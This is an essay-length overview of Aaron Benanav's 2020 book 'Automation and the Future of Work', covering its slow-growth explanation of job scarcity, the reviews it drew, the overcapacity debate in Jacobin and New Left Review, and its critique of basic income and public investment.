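# Aaron Benanav's "Automation and the Future of Work" (2020) and how it was received

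## The book, the essays it grew from, and the view it opposes

Aaron Benanav's *Automation and the Future of Work* is a short book about why so many people cannot find secure, decently paid work. Verso, a left-wing publisher, released it in November 2020, after a decade in which economists, technology executives and politicians had warned that robots and software were destroying jobs. Benanav agrees that the world has too few jobs, but he attributes the shortage much more to slow economic growth than to machinery. In his account, growth has been slowing since the early 1970s, and this keeps employers from wanting more workers. In the closing chapters, he argues that a society could securely meet everyone's needs without first automating all its work.

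Benanav is an economic historian. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2015, with a global history of unemployment written under the historians Robert Brenner and Perry Anderson. He taught at the University of Chicago until 2020, moved to Humboldt University in Berlin, and has been at Cornell since 2024. He draws heavily on Brenner, and the book's central explanation of slow growth is a version of Brenner's "long downturn", which starts from a world with more factories than its markets can keep busy.

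In the preface to the German edition, *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* (2021), Benanav gives a more personal account of how he came to the subject. His father did research on automation and left academia for the start-ups of the 1990s. Benanav spent his high-school summers interning beside him, writing web code, and decided that the industry offered little fulfillment. After the 2008 financial crisis, he joined the protest movements and the group behind *Endnotes*, a journal of communist theory whose collectively written texts, he says, strongly influenced the book. He then came to the literature on automation through Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, critics of *Endnotes* who became two of his main opponents.

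### The automation discourse

"Automation discourse" is Benanav's name for a social theory that he finds among liberals, conservatives and socialists alike. In the first of the two essays from which the book grew, *Automation and the Future of Work—1*, he reduces it to four propositions:

1. Ever more advanced machines are already displacing workers, and "technological unemployment" is rising as a result.
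2. This displacement shows that we are close to a largely automated society, in which machines and intelligent computers do nearly all work.
3. Automation ought to free humanity from toil, but most people must work in order to live, so the dream may turn into a nightmare.
4. The only way to prevent a catastrophe of mass unemployment is therefore a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

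The best-known writers on his list are Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, whose *The Second Machine Age* (2014) describes an "inflection point" after which technologies from science fiction become everyday objects. They expect these machines to create great wealth but see no economic law that guarantees most workers a share of it. Martin Ford, in *Rise of the Robots* (2015), fears an "automated feudalism" in which the rich no longer need the poor even as customers. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, centered his 2020 US presidential campaign on basic income. All of them expect some form of capitalism to survive.

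On the left, Srnicek and Williams argue in *Inventing the Future* (2015) that only a socialist government could deliver what full automation promises. Aaron Bastani coined the phrase "fully automated luxury communism" for a similar hope and later wrote a book on it. The four propositions fit some of these people better than others. Benanav himself describes Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Ford as wanting some guaranteed income outside wages, such as a negative income tax, which is not quite the universal payment of the fourth proposition. Still, their views have much in common, and Benanav can point to powerful people who think along the same lines. Bill Gates wanted a tax on robots. Elon Musk thought a basic income would become more and more necessary. Barack Obama, in his farewell address, named automation ahead of foreign trade as the source of the next economic dislocations.

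To test these claims, Benanav defines automation strictly, as a machine's complete replacement of a kind of human labor. He takes the idea from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, where a whole job classification vanishes. However many telephone calls people make, for example, no company will hire another switchboard operator. Most new machinery instead makes each worker more productive and leaves the occupation in place. New equipment on a car assembly line reduces the number of workers needed per car, but if output per worker doubles and production doubles too, the factory needs just as many workers. The growth of output therefore matters as much for employment as the growth of productivity, and the next step of Benanav's argument depends on this point.

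Benanav admits the two kinds of technology are very hard to tell apart in practice. One well-known study from the Oxford Martin School put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of automation. A later one from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, put 14 percent of its members' jobs at high risk, with another 32 percent likely to change significantly. He doubts that even the higher figure would mark a break with the past, since by one count 57 percent of the jobs people did in the 1960s have disappeared. On his reading, automation has gone on throughout the history of capitalism, while excitement about it has come and gone.

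Benanav finds this excitement about automation in the 1830s, in Charles Babbage's and Andrew Ure's books about the automatic factory, and again in the 1930s, the 1950s, the 1980s and the 2010s. He argues that anxiety about jobs revives it each time. The 2010s revival followed the 2008 crisis, when unemployment had jumped, recoveries were producing few jobs, and labor's share of national income had been falling for decades. Manche and Carbonell (2022), in *Repoliticising the future of work*, accept this timing and add that the soaring share prices of the big technology companies made the story about automation easier to believe.

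Benanav begins the first essay with the new machines that were also part of the background, including driverless trucks, computers that devise new strategies for the game of Go and programs learning to detect cancer. He then points out that robots in 2019 still could not open doors or fold laundry. He grants that earlier false alarms about automation do not prove that the next one will be false, because a technical breakthrough could come at any time. The robots' failures serve more as illustration than as argument. His case rests on the condition of the economy into which the machines are introduced, and Horgan (2021) observes that the limits of current technology do not much trouble him.

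### Why he sympathizes with his opponents

Benanav says early in the first essay that he prefers the left-wing automation theorists to their critics because they have drawn attention to a real shortage of work and tried to imagine a remedy on the same scale. Many economists had treated that shortage as a problem of rich countries only. Borrowing an idea from the critic Fredric Jameson, he calls the theorists "our late capitalist utopians". In the preface he says they have thought harder than any other writers he knows about how a society after capitalism might organize itself.

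Benanav objects that their utopias are technocratic, because machines and clever policy create the new world and ordinary people have little part in making it. The sympathy seems to have been at least partly mutual, since Srnicek endorsed Benanav's book as a must-read.

Benanav answers the four propositions with four claims, which *Swan Song of the Ultraleft* (Balakrishnan, 2022) lists in order. First, demand for labor has weakened because fairly ordinary technical progress has combined with deepening economic stagnation, not because of an unprecedented leap in technology. Second, this weakness appears mainly as underemployment (work with too few hours, low pay or little security) and much less as mass unemployment. Third, a basic income introduced under these conditions would be more likely to prop up an unequal society than to lead out of it. Fourth, only social struggle from below can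 bring about the better society that the automation theorists imagine.

Benanav accepts that machines destroy jobs. In *Automation and the Future of Work—2*, the second essay, he calls technology a "secondary cause" of the weak demand for labor, and he thinks robots able to sew clothes or assemble electronics could quickly eliminate many jobs. He disagrees with the automation theorists about what the main cause is.

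### The chapters

The book has six chapters and a postscript. Chapter 1 presents the automation discourse, its history and its followers. Chapter 2 covers deindustrialization, the fall in manufacturing's share of employment. In the United States, that share fell from 22 percent in 1970 to 8 percent in 2017. Factory output did not fall with it, and automation theorists take this pattern as proof of their view. Chapter 3, on stagnation, extends the argument from manufacturing to the whole economy.

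Chapter 4, which Verso excerpted as *A Low Demand For Labor*, describes how people who cannot find good jobs take poor ones instead. In the same chapter, Benanav responds sharply to Ford, whose worst nightmare was an economic system that adapts to displaced labor, by arguing that this has already happened.

Chapter 5 is about remedies. Benanav considers public spending to raise demand, in the tradition of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and then UBI, and concludes that neither is sufficient. Chapter 6, "Necessity and Freedom", is a thought experiment about a society that shares out necessary work and guarantees everyone a living. In the postscript, Benanav asks who might bring such a society about.

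Lola Seaton, who profiled Benanav for the New Statesman, divides the book into an analytic half and a utopian half, and compares them with the two parts of Marx's ambition, to interpret the world and to change it. The description is apt, though the halves are unequal. In the German edition, the four analytic chapters fill 90 pages and the rest fills 52. The chapter on remedies takes up 24 of those 52 pages and is still mostly criticism, which leaves 28 for the positive vision of a different society and the postscript. The book outlines life after capitalism but doesn't offer a worked-out design, and Benanav told Seaton that he was already working on a sequel.

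### From two essays to a book

Benanav first published the argument as essays in two consecutive issues of the New Left Review, starting with *NLR 119* (2019), the September/October issue. Reviewers disagree about how much he revised the essays for the book. Penner (2021), in *Aaron Benanav, Automation and the Future of Work*, calls the book an expanded version of them, while Balakrishnan says Benanav put it together from "two unrevised pieces". Comparing the texts shows that Penner is right, and some of the evidence is in the passages Balakrishnan quotes.

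In the fourth proposition, for example, the 2019 essay refers simply to a mass-unemployment catastrophe. In the book, as Balakrishnan quotes it, Benanav adds that one was unfolding in the United States in 2020, "although for very different reasons". Near the end of the first essay, he wrote in general terms that technology might threaten many jobs in a slow-growing economy. The book gives a specific example, the rapid loss of American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010, which also appears in a fragment of the Spanish edition, *La automatización y el futuro del trabajo* (2023).

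In a more substantive change, Benanav gave falling investment a more prominent place in his explanation of weak labor demand. The first essay mentions it as one link in the chain of causes, but his summary there names only overcrowded markets and economic slowdown. In the Spanish fragment he names it alongside the other two, and Manche and Carbonell quote a sentence from the English book in which "underinvestment" stands next to overcapacity.

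The pandemic material is new because the essays predate COVID-19. Tom Hazeldine, in *Automation and the Future of Work: a Letter from the Editor* (2020), recalls that Benanav was still expanding the essays that spring and wrote in mid-March to ask whether his March 22 deadline still applied. The additions include a passage in chapter 4 on the COVID-19 recession and another in the book's closing pages on how the virus interrupted the worldwide protests of 2019. Penner, who admires the book, finds these references dutiful and complains that Benanav has "covidized" an argument that did not need it.

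The preface also belongs to the book rather than the essays, although parts of it resemble the opening of the second essay. Benanav signed the German version in February 2021, so it may differ from the English one. But Seaton had already quoted the preface's praise of the automation theorists in January, so at least that passage was in the original.

Other parts of the book that look new were already in the second essay. *La automatización y el futuro del trabajo -II* (2020), a section-by-section summary of that essay from Mexico's national university (UNAM), shows that the essay criticized UBI, discussed capital strikes (owners withholding investment to defeat policies they dislike) and the realms of necessity and freedom, and closed with a section on agents of change. The book's postscript is therefore an updated version of that closing section.

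Reading notes on the website Anagora quote two further passages from the book, one on the failures of Keynesian spending and one on Thomas Paine, who in 1797 proposed a lump-sum payment to every young adult. The UNAM summary mentions neither. Benanav may well have written both for the book, but their absence from the summary is weak evidence of this, since a summary can leave things out.

Balakrishnan's remark has some merit if he meant the thesis. All four counter-claims appear in the 2019 essays in nearly the same terms, and the new material does not alter them. Verso published a paperback in April 2022, and by 2024 the book had appeared in ten other languages, including Spanish, German, Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

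### Who reviewed it

Most reviews appeared in left-wing magazines and in journals of labor studies and social theory, and most were favorable. Seaton's January 2021 profile in the New Statesman calls the book a "seminal debut". Tom Lordan's *An End to Growth* (2021), published the same month in the Dublin Review of Books, calls it a "penetrating study" and Benanav a rising star. Penner's review appeared that autumn in the Canadian journal *Labour/Le Travail*. He found the book excellent and its economic history convincing, but had reservations about Benanav dismissing "post-work" thought, including recent Marxist-feminist writing, in a paragraph. The Nation's *Labor Without Love* (2022) pairs the book with Sarah Jaffe's *Work Won't Love You Back* and recommends the two together as an indispensable guide to work today.

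Several reviewers considered Benanav's book together with Jason E. Smith's *Smart Machines and Service Work*, which came out within weeks of it and also gives stagnation more weight than robots. Horgan reviewed the two in *Radical Philosophy* in winter 2021, and The Brooklyn Rail published a joint discussion in June 2021. In the *Journal of Cultural Economy* in February 2022, Manche and Carbonell praised both authors for treating unemployment as a political question again, but thought that the claims about insecure work went further than the data.

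*Automation will not abolish work* (2021), a review for the British socialist group Workers' Liberty, contrasts Benanav's emphasis on social relationships and needs with the individualism of some left-wing automation theorists, such as Bastani. Balakrishnan's long essay in *Sublation* (May 2022) is by far the most hostile response. He thinks the book's economic logic is defective, the evidence is against it, and the politics are remote from reality.

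Daily newspapers and economics journals seem to have paid the book little attention. The publisher quotes one reviewer from a daily, the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, and none from an economics journal. Newspapers did take an interest in Benanav himself. *The Guardian* printed two articles by him in 2020, and *Helsingin Sanomat* and *Corriere della Sera* interviewed him. The people who examined his economics most closely were other writers on the left, and their disagreement with him continued after the reviews. In late 2023, Jacobin's *Political Choices Undermined the Workers’ Movement, Not Deindustrialization* disputed claims from the book that Benanav had repeated in the same magazine, in an exchange with Seth Ackerman over whether Brenner's long downturn had happened as described.

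## Why work is scarce: the argument from slow growth

Benanav's explanation for the shortage of good jobs has four premises. First, employment depends on how fast output grows compared with productivity. Second, output growth in manufacturing has fallen much further than productivity growth since the early 1970s. Third, output growth fell because the world had built too many factories, and no other sector has grown fast enough to take manufacturing's place. Fourth, workers experience the resulting weak demand for labor mostly as underemployment. Critics largely accept the first two premises and dispute the other two.

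### Output, productivity and jobs

Labor productivity is output per worker, so output equals the number of workers multiplied by their productivity. For small yearly changes, one can therefore subtract one growth rate from the other:

growth of employment ≈ growth of output − growth of labor productivity

Benanav's main example is French manufacturing. Between 2001 and 2017 its output grew by 0.9 percent a year and its productivity by 2.7 percent, which implies a loss of about 1.75 percent of jobs a year. Benanav reports 1.7 percent, and the difference comes from rounding. At that rate, a sector loses about a quarter of its jobs in sixteen years.

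Between 1950 and 1973, French factories raised productivity nearly twice as fast, by 5.2 percent a year. They still added jobs, by 0.7 percent a year, because output grew by 5.9 percent. In the later period, output growth was 5 percentage points lower and productivity growth 2.5 points lower. If productivity growth alone had slowed, French factories would have added jobs faster than before. Faster mechanization cannot explain why they began to shed workers, since productivity was growing more slowly.

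Machines affect employment in the same way whether they replace workers or assist them. In the book's first chapter, which a Moscow journal published in Russian as *Дискурс автоматизации* (2022), Benanav imagines a shop that installs four self-checkout machines with one attendant. One could say that the cashier's occupation has vanished or that each cashier now runs three extra machines. Either way, the shop needs fewer people per sale, and it will employ fewer people unless sales grow enough to make up for it.

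None of this shows what causes what, because the equation is true by definition and holds whichever term changes first. Socialist Project's *Post-Capitalist Futures* takes Benanav to mean that weak output holds productivity back. The same numbers would also fit weak productivity holding output back, or a fall in investment slowing both. Benanav himself gives an example of productivity driving output. Until the 1960s, manufacturing jobs grew fastest in the industries that innovated fastest, because their prices fell and customers bought more. So it isn't safe to assume that output growth would stay the same if productivity growth changed.

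Balakrishnan argues at length that Benanav's formula contains no economic mechanism. He adds that if output keeps growing slowly, any real burst of automation must destroy a great many jobs, so the automation theorists would be right about the danger. Benanav more or less concedes this when he calls technology a secondary cause. To show that it is only secondary, he needs a separate account of why output slowed.

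### What happened in manufacturing

The slowdown itself is well documented. World manufacturing output grew by 7.1 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, 4.8 percent in the 1970s, 3.0 percent between 1980 and 2007, and 1.6 percent between 2008 and 2014. Those figures include China's enormous expansion. In the rich countries, manufacturing's share of employment fell steeply:

| Country | Share of jobs, 1970 | Share of jobs, 2017 | Fall in number of manufacturing jobs since postwar peak |
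|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 8% | about a third |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 8% | 67% |
| France | 23% | 9% | 50% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | about a third |
| Italy | 25% | 15% | about a third |
| Japan | 25% | 15% | about a third |

Manufacturing output, adjusted for inflation, more than doubled over these years in every country in the table except the United Kingdom, where it rose by a quarter. Benanav concludes that companies moving production abroad cannot be the whole explanation. To judge whether automation is the explanation, he has to look at productivity growth.

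A machine that replaces workers raises the output of each worker who remains. If machines were replacing people at an accelerating pace, productivity growth should have risen, but it fell. The economist Robert Solow remarked that we see the computer age everywhere "except in the productivity statistics". In German manufacturing, productivity growth fell from 6.3 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s to 2.4 percent after 2000, even though German and Japanese firms use about 60 percent more industrial robots per worker than American firms.

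The United States looks like an exception, with official productivity growth in manufacturing of around 3 percent a year since 1950. Benanav considers this figure inflated because statisticians count a faster computer as if it were more computers. Measured productivity in computers and electronics rose by over 10 percent a year between 1987 and 2011, compared with about 2 percent in the rest of manufacturing. The adjustment is reasonable, since a faster computer is worth more to its buyer, but it is a poor guide to how many people a computer factory needs. Even with this adjustment, American manufacturing output per hour was lower in 2017 than in 2010.

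Slow productivity growth is stronger evidence against the automation theorists in manufacturing than in the economy as a whole. In Jacobin's *Automation Isn’t the Cause of Unemployment* (2023), Benanav looks for the answer to Solow's puzzle in the kinds of work people do. If workers leave productive factories for less productive service jobs, average productivity can stagnate even while computers transform many workplaces. But that shift can't explain slow productivity growth within manufacturing, which remains a problem for the automation theorists.

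Automation theorists also have trouble explaining the pattern across countries. Germany, Japan and South Korea are among the heaviest users of robots, yet manufacturing's share of employment has fallen less in Germany and Japan than in Britain or America. Benanav argues that their firms use robots to win sales from foreign competitors. This protects German and Japanese workers partly at the expense of workers elsewhere, so the pattern doesn't show that robots are harmless to employment worldwide.

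Some reviewers praised Benanav's use of these figures. Tom Lordan, in the Dublin Review of Books, points out that Benanav uses the same data as his opponents and adds little new research, but credits him with a gift for choosing the figures that matter and explaining them. *Book Review*, a Marxist essay posted on the McCaine website, singles out his emphasis on falling output growth over rising productivity growth, and calls it an important check on inflated ideas of what capitalism can do. The praise seems deserved, because many people had attributed the gap between output and productivity to faster productivity growth.

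### Overcapacity

To explain why output slowed, Benanav turns to Brenner's *The Economics of Global Turbulence*, a history of the American, German and Japanese economies after 1945. Crafts, in *Profits of Doom*, considers its combination of breadth and length of coverage unmatched by any other single work. The mechanism goes roughly as follows:

1. After the Second World War, the United States shared its technology with allies such as Germany and Japan and accepted exchange rates that made their exports cheap. Their companies built modern factories and paid lower wages than American ones.
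2. In the mid-1960s these companies began selling in the American market at low prices. The share of imports in American purchases of manufactured goods rose from under 7 percent to 16 percent by the early 1970s.
3. American firms did not leave the crowded industries. They had already paid for plants that they could not easily sell or convert, so staying made sense even at a poor return. Prices fell.
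4. Lower prices reduced the income from each dollar of capital, and with it the rate of profit. Firms invested less, and output grew more slowly.
5. Newcomers in South Korea, Taiwan and later China built still more factories, since manufactured goods remained the main thing a poor country could hope to export.

An example clarifies the fourth step. The rate of profit is profits' share of output multiplied by output per unit of capital. Suppose $100 of capital yields $50 of output and owners keep 30 percent, for a profit of $15. If falling prices reduce output to $40, profit drops to $12, even though workers' share has not grown. Brenner thinks most of the fall in profits happened this way, and he rejects the theory that wage demands caused it.

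Overcapacity here means more capacity than firms can use at profitable prices. Lordan's paraphrase, that existing factories are largely enough to meet the world's needs, is a different and much less plausible idea. The economist J. W. Mason attributed another version to Brenner, in which producers fight over a fixed amount of demand. Benanav rejects this reading in *A Dissipating Glut* (2023). He argues that government spending raises output, but that each round of stimulus achieves less than the one before. Competition becomes closer to zero-sum because growth is slow. If world income grows by 2 percent a year, a country can use exports to grow by 4 or 8 percent only by taking customers from other countries, which then grow by less than 2 percent.

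A slump in manufacturing would matter less if another sector took over, as manufacturing once took over from farming. According to Benanav, farming employed 25 percent of workers in France, 42 percent in Japan and 47 percent in Italy in 1950; by 2010 the figure was under 5 percent in all three countries. Balakrishnan asks why anyone should worry about the decline of factory work when almost nobody worries about the decline of farm work. Benanav answers that people leaving the land could move into factories, where each of them produced much more. People leaving factories mostly go into services, where productivity is hard to raise because a worker who serves more customers usually serves each of them less well. In France, service productivity grew by only 0.6 percent a year between 2001 and 2017.

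When a service is industrialized, it often stops being a service, as when households bought washing machines and stopped paying laundries. The service sector therefore consists partly of activities that have not yet been industrialized. As services came to make up more of the economy, overall growth fell too. French GDP grew by 5.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, and by 1.2 percent a year between 2001 and 2017.

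The Workers' Liberty reviewer thinks Benanav puts too much weight on manufacturing, because services employ most people in rich countries and over 45 percent worldwide. Benanav's own figures, 74 percent in rich countries and 52 percent worldwide, strengthen the point. The reviewer adds that nobody can predict how a new technology will spread by extending old economic trends. This is a fair criticism of Benanav's forecast, though not of his history. The 0.6 percent figure describes services between 2001 and 2017 and may not hold for the machines of later decades.

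### The dispute over the long downturn

Seth Ackerman attacked Brenner's theory in Jacobin's *Robert Brenner’s Unprofitable Theory of Global Stagnation* (2023). He doubts that there has been any stagnation to explain and sees the postwar boom as the exception. In data for 70 countries, output per person grew by 2.53 percent a year between 1973 and 2018, which is slower than the 3.51 percent of 1948–73 but faster than the average of about 2 percent for all 45-year periods since 1870.

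Ackerman's numbers make "stagnation" a poor word for the world economy as a whole, but they weaken Benanav's claim about jobs less. Output per person rises mainly through productivity, and growth from higher productivity doesn't by itself create work. Benanav had also anticipated the comparison with earlier periods. He says growth before 1914 was closer to today's rate, but many people then lived in the countryside and produced much of what they needed, while far more people now depend on finding a job.

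Ackerman's second objection concerns profits. Measuring the rate of profit requires knowing how much capital exists, which depends on how fast buildings and machines wear out. American statisticians rely on estimates of this wear that are more than 40 years old, and these put the American profit rate at around 18 to 20 percent after 1985. When government researchers substituted Canadian figures, which come from regular surveys of businesses, the rate rose from 16 percent in the late 1980s to about 30 percent after the pandemic.

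Joshua Rahtz defends Brenner in New Left Review's *Mapping Turbulence*. He objects that Ackerman's worldwide ratio of profits to investment combines manufacturing with all other sectors, while Brenner's theory is about manufacturing. He says that recoveries did occur, but in finance, or in one country at the expense of another. This is a reasonable reply about the worldwide ratio, but it doesn't address the problem of measuring wear and tear. It also creates a difficulty, because if profits across the economy recovered and investment didn't, low profits can't explain why investment stayed weak.

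It is also unclear why cheap manufactured goods did not help other industries more by lowering their costs, and why firms would still have too much capacity after investing too little for fifty years. Benanav replied within weeks, in Jacobin's *We're All Stagnationists Now* (2023), that farming has combined low investment with excess capacity for generations, since owners in an industry whose share of spending keeps shrinking can withdraw capital every year and still have too much. He added that service firms did benefit from cheaper goods but had few ways to use them to become more efficient.

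In the same reply, Benanav revises the theory. Overcapacity may explain how the downturn began, and may still describe manufacturing, but he now attributes continued slow growth in the whole economy to the shift into services. The book included both factors but gave overcapacity more weight. In it, Benanav argued that "decades of industrial overcapacity killed the manufacturing growth engine" and that services failed to replace it.

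The revision largely answers an objection Balakrishnan raised in 2022. In Brenner's theory, a long slump should eventually bankrupt the weakest producers and make room for new growth. It hasn't, because governments and central banks have repeatedly expanded debt, which has prevented a depression but also kept inefficient firms alive. This explains why a downturn might last a very long time, but not why it would be permanent. Balakrishnan complained that Benanav ignored the rate of profit and mentioned finance only in passing, and so could not explain why growth would never return. The complaint about profit is a little unfair, since Benanav does list falling profits among the steps in his argument, but the one about finance is stronger. Balakrishnan thought Benanav would do better to rely on secular stagnation, the mainstream idea that mature economies grow slowly for lasting reasons, and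 by 2023 Benanav had moved much closer to it.

This makes his position easier to defend but less specifically a criticism of capitalism, because if services are hard to make more productive, that will be true under any system. Benanav accepts that a socialist society would face the same dwindling opportunities for investment, but argues that it would cope better.

### Underemployment and the supply of workers

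Even if growth has slowed for good, jobs aren't necessarily disappearing. In Benanav's own figures for France, total output grew by 1.2 percent a year and service productivity by 0.6 percent, so employment outside the factories must have been rising. Balakrishnan points out that unemployment in the leading economies had been falling for almost a decade by 2022.

Benanav answers that most people cannot afford to stay unemployed, so they take poor jobs and become underemployed instead. Balakrishnan calls this evasive because Benanav concedes that underemployment is "more difficult to measure" but still relies on it getting worse. Balakrishnan suggests counting hours of work instead of workers. If employers want 1 percent fewer total hours and the number of people in work rises by 1 percent, average hours per worker must fall by about 2 percent, which a formula that counts only workers would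 not show.

Data on hours worked would help measure only part of what Benanav means by underemployment. Statistical agencies usually define it as working short hours while wanting, and being available for, more. Benanav also includes full-time workers with bad pay or no security, and no single data series covers all these groups. Anyone who claims that underemployment is continuously rising ought to be able to say what would count as a fall. Manche and Carbonell's doubts about his evidence on insecure work apply most strongly to this claim.

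Bad jobs may also have a cause other than slow growth. The 2023 reply to Benanav in Jacobin blames political attacks on workers' bargaining power, which could make work insecure even where demand for labor is high. Benanav thinks slow growth and these attacks go together, because employers with few good investments try to protect their incomes by holding down wages, and a slack labor market makes this easier. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to look at what happens when workers become scarce.

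Benanav had predicted that pandemic unemployment would "slowly but surely resolve itself into higher levels of underemployment", but employers in the United States instead ran short of workers. The Nation's *Has Labor Become More or Less Powerful Over the Last Two Decades?* contrasts his book with the mass resignations of 2021, the union victories at Starbucks and Amazon, and a rapid rise in wages after decades of stagnation. Benanav acknowledged in 2023 that pay differences had narrowed to a degree not seen since 1995–2000. His forecast was wrong, but the episode still supports his view that workers' bargaining power depends heavily on the demand for labor, because pay improved when demand was strong.

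Balakrishnan's deeper objection is that Benanav says much about the demand for labor and very little about its supply. Between 1980 and 2018 the world's workforce grew by about 75 percent, or more than 1.5 billion people, as China and the former Soviet bloc joined the world market, women entered paid work in large numbers, and populations grew. The shortage of jobs over those decades was therefore partly due to the number of people looking for them. In the rich countries this growth is now ending, as large generations retire and birth rates fall. If output slows because there are fewer workers, the remaining workers need not be short of jobs. Benanav's revised theory counts slower population growth among the causes of slow economic growth, which makes his neglect of labor supply more serious.

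Benanav's argument fits poorer countries better than rich ones. *Book Review* objects that he treats both as subject to much the same process, although huge unemployment and underemployment are more typical of poor countries. The reviewer expects the theory to work best in places like Egypt, which have many educated people and little suitable work for them. Benanav notes that most of the new workers since 1980 lived in poorer countries and sought jobs just as the growth of manufactured exports was slowing. There, a growing workforce and weak job creation worsened each other's effects. In an aging rich country, a shrinking workforce may offset slow growth, so underemployment is much less certain to keep rising.

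## What to do about it: basic income, public investment and a world without scarcity

If slow growth explains the shortage of good jobs, governments could try to raise growth through public investment, or introduce a universal basic income. Benanav rejects both, largely because the owners of capital would still decide how much to invest and where, and could use that power to defeat any reform that threatened them. He wants society to take over those decisions. Reviewers liked his picture of the resulting society much more than his account of how to reach it.

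### Public investment

Part of Benanav's case against Keynesian policy is historical. Barker (2020) quotes the main steps in *From Keynes to the Keynesians*, a reply to the book on its publisher's website. Benanav argues that the postwar boom needed little or no public stimulus, and that governments began spending in earnest against downturns only in the 1970s, when firms were already cutting investment. Governments borrowed in each slump, then struggled to raise taxes in the weak recovery that followed. Public debt became as large relative to GDP as at any time outside the 1940s, yet growth stayed slow.

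Barker doubts that this record shows that stimulus failed. Much of the stimulus after 2008 came from central banks, which made credit cheap but could not make anyone invest it productively, while many governments kept their budgets tight. A high debt ratio doesn't prove that a government spent generously, either. Greece's debt ratio peaked in 2018 because austerity had shrunk its economy. The Japanese government spent heavily after the crash of the 1990s, and the economist Richard Koo estimates that GDP would have fallen by one-half to two-thirds without this spending. Even if that estimate is much too high, Japan's slow growth doesn't show that the spending was useless.

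Horgan, in *Android paranoia*, cites similar doubts from Alexis Moraitis and Jack Copley. They argue that governments did not use the borrowed money to support ordinary people's purchasing power, and they question whether states that plan investment or regulate competition are unable to address overcapacity.

Barker's own history partly supports Benanav. From Kennedy to Carter, American governments used tax breaks to encourage private investment. A new factory adds to demand while being built and to capacity once finished, so investment booms tended to leave more idle capacity. But this only counts against subsidizing private investment. Keynes wanted public control of investment, which could fund things other than more factories for crowded markets, and Barker considers that idea still untested.

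Benanav's political argument is therefore more important. If a government tried to take over much of a country's investment, owners who expected to lose control could cancel projects, close plants and move money abroad. Unemployment would rise, and this capital strike would put the government under pressure to retreat. Benanav's example is Sweden's Meidner Plan, a scheme to transfer ownership of companies gradually to society as a whole. According to UNAM's summary of the second essay, he holds that Sweden abandoned the plan because of the threat of disinvestment during the crises of the 1970s. He expects a similar plan to be harder now, because workers' organizations are weaker and growth is slower.

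### Basic income

Supporters of universal basic income (UBI) have very different aims. Charles Murray, on the right, hopes it will revive Christian faith and monogamous marriage. On the center-left, Philippe Van Parijs would keep the welfare state and pay people enough to cover their basic needs. Yannick Vanderborght has suggested a payment of a quarter of GDP per person, or about $15,500 a year in the United States in 2019. Srnicek and Williams want the payment to rise as automation advances, until people can buy most goods and services without a wage.

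Horgan commends Benanav for not rejecting universal basic income (UBI) merely because neoliberals and racists have also supported it. He sees particular value in UBI in the United States, where racism shaped welfare programs that treat the poor with suspicion. He worries that a small UBI would reduce poverty while making a very unequal society easier to accept.

Left-wing advocates of basic income argue that a secure income would give people the time and confidence to organize. Benanav doubts this, because money also lets people meet their needs without relying on their neighbors, which can weaken their ability to act together. Horgan thinks he is partly right, since we can't assume people will devote their free time to worthy causes.

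A large UBI would be harder to pay for in a slow-growing economy. Suppose national income is 100 and the government wants to raise the UBI from 25 percent of national income to 35 percent over ten years. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year, the income left for everything else rises from 75 to about 96. If it grows by 1 percent a year, the income left falls to about 72. In the slow economy, somebody has to lose income, and Benanav expects a zero-sum conflict between workers and owners, in which owners could again stop investing.

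Balakrishnan asks why this counts against UBI. If the economy is already stagnant, workers can't avoid a zero-sum conflict, and Benanav wants them to win one over control of production. Benanav could best reply that workers who won only a larger payment would leave their opponents in charge of investment. But this is only a reason to make further demands alongside UBI.

Benanav partly accepts this. In the second essay, he says that if workers' struggles fail, a slightly higher social wage in the form of UBI may be the best they will get. According to UNAM, he also makes a more positive concession, that a basic income could be part of a wider project of human freedom if a society greatly expanded education and health care, shared necessary work and partly socialized its industries. This brings him close to Horgan's "yes and" advocates, who want UBI together with free public services and the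 repeal of anti-union laws. His criticism applies mainly to those who expect the payment to transform society by itself.

### Whether control of investment decides everything

*Book Review* traces both rejections to the traditional Marxist critique of social democracy, which holds that a movement strong enough to force a generous UBI or a Meidner Plan on the owners of capital would also be strong enough to overthrow them, and should do that instead. Balakrishnan compares this to telling workers to drop their wage demands now because they could abolish wages once they were powerful enough.

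The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Benanav supports existing struggles and does not ask anyone to stop striking for higher pay. But it exposes a weak assumption. Movements may be strong enough to win one reform but far too weak to replace the whole economy, and winning that reform may help them grow. Benanav writes that disinvestment "neuters all worker-empowering policies as soon as they are born", but his own history suggests otherwise. In the book's sixth chapter, *Necessity and Freedom*, he says that European welfare states could not adapt to slowing growth and deindustrialization, which implies that they had worked tolerably well before. A capital strike is a serious danger to reform, but its success probably depends on how fast the economy is growing, how well workers are organized and how easily money can leave the country.

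Horgan asks why, if Benanav rejects UBI and stimulus as impractical, his own far more ambitious proposal isn't impractical too. Public control of investment might last longer than UBI once achieved, because private owners could no longer withhold investment, but it is surely harder to achieve. Benanav's argument about capital strikes supports only the claim that it would last. Horgan suggests that some of the best reasons for his vision are moral ones.

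### Necessary work and free time

Many automation theorists model a better future on *Star Trek*, where a machine called the replicator can make almost anything and nobody needs money. Benanav instead starts from a world in which everyone has enough health care, education and welfare to develop their abilities, and asks what would have to change to make it possible. Some work would clearly remain in that world. Alex Gourevitch's *Post Work Socialism* (2022) makes the same point against UBI, arguing that a society can't free people from work by paying everyone and remaining indifferent to whether anyone works.

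Benanav proposes dividing life into a realm of necessity, which contains the work a society cannot do without, and a realm of freedom, which contains everything else. He traces the distinction to ancient Greece, where Aristotle assigned necessary work to slaves and freedom to citizens. In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More made it a division within each person's life. His islanders abolish money and private property and share the work so that everyone has time to develop their minds, although they still keep slaves. Étienne Cabet, a French radical who read More in exile, added machinery to shorten the necessary work. Marx took much from this tradition but insisted that ordinary people would have to create such a society themselves rather than receive it from a wise lawgiver.

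W. E. B. Du Bois estimated that "three to six hours" of necessary labor per person, presumably per day, would be enough. Over a five-day week, that is between 15 hours, which would change most people's lives, and 30, which is not far below the hours of an ordinary job.

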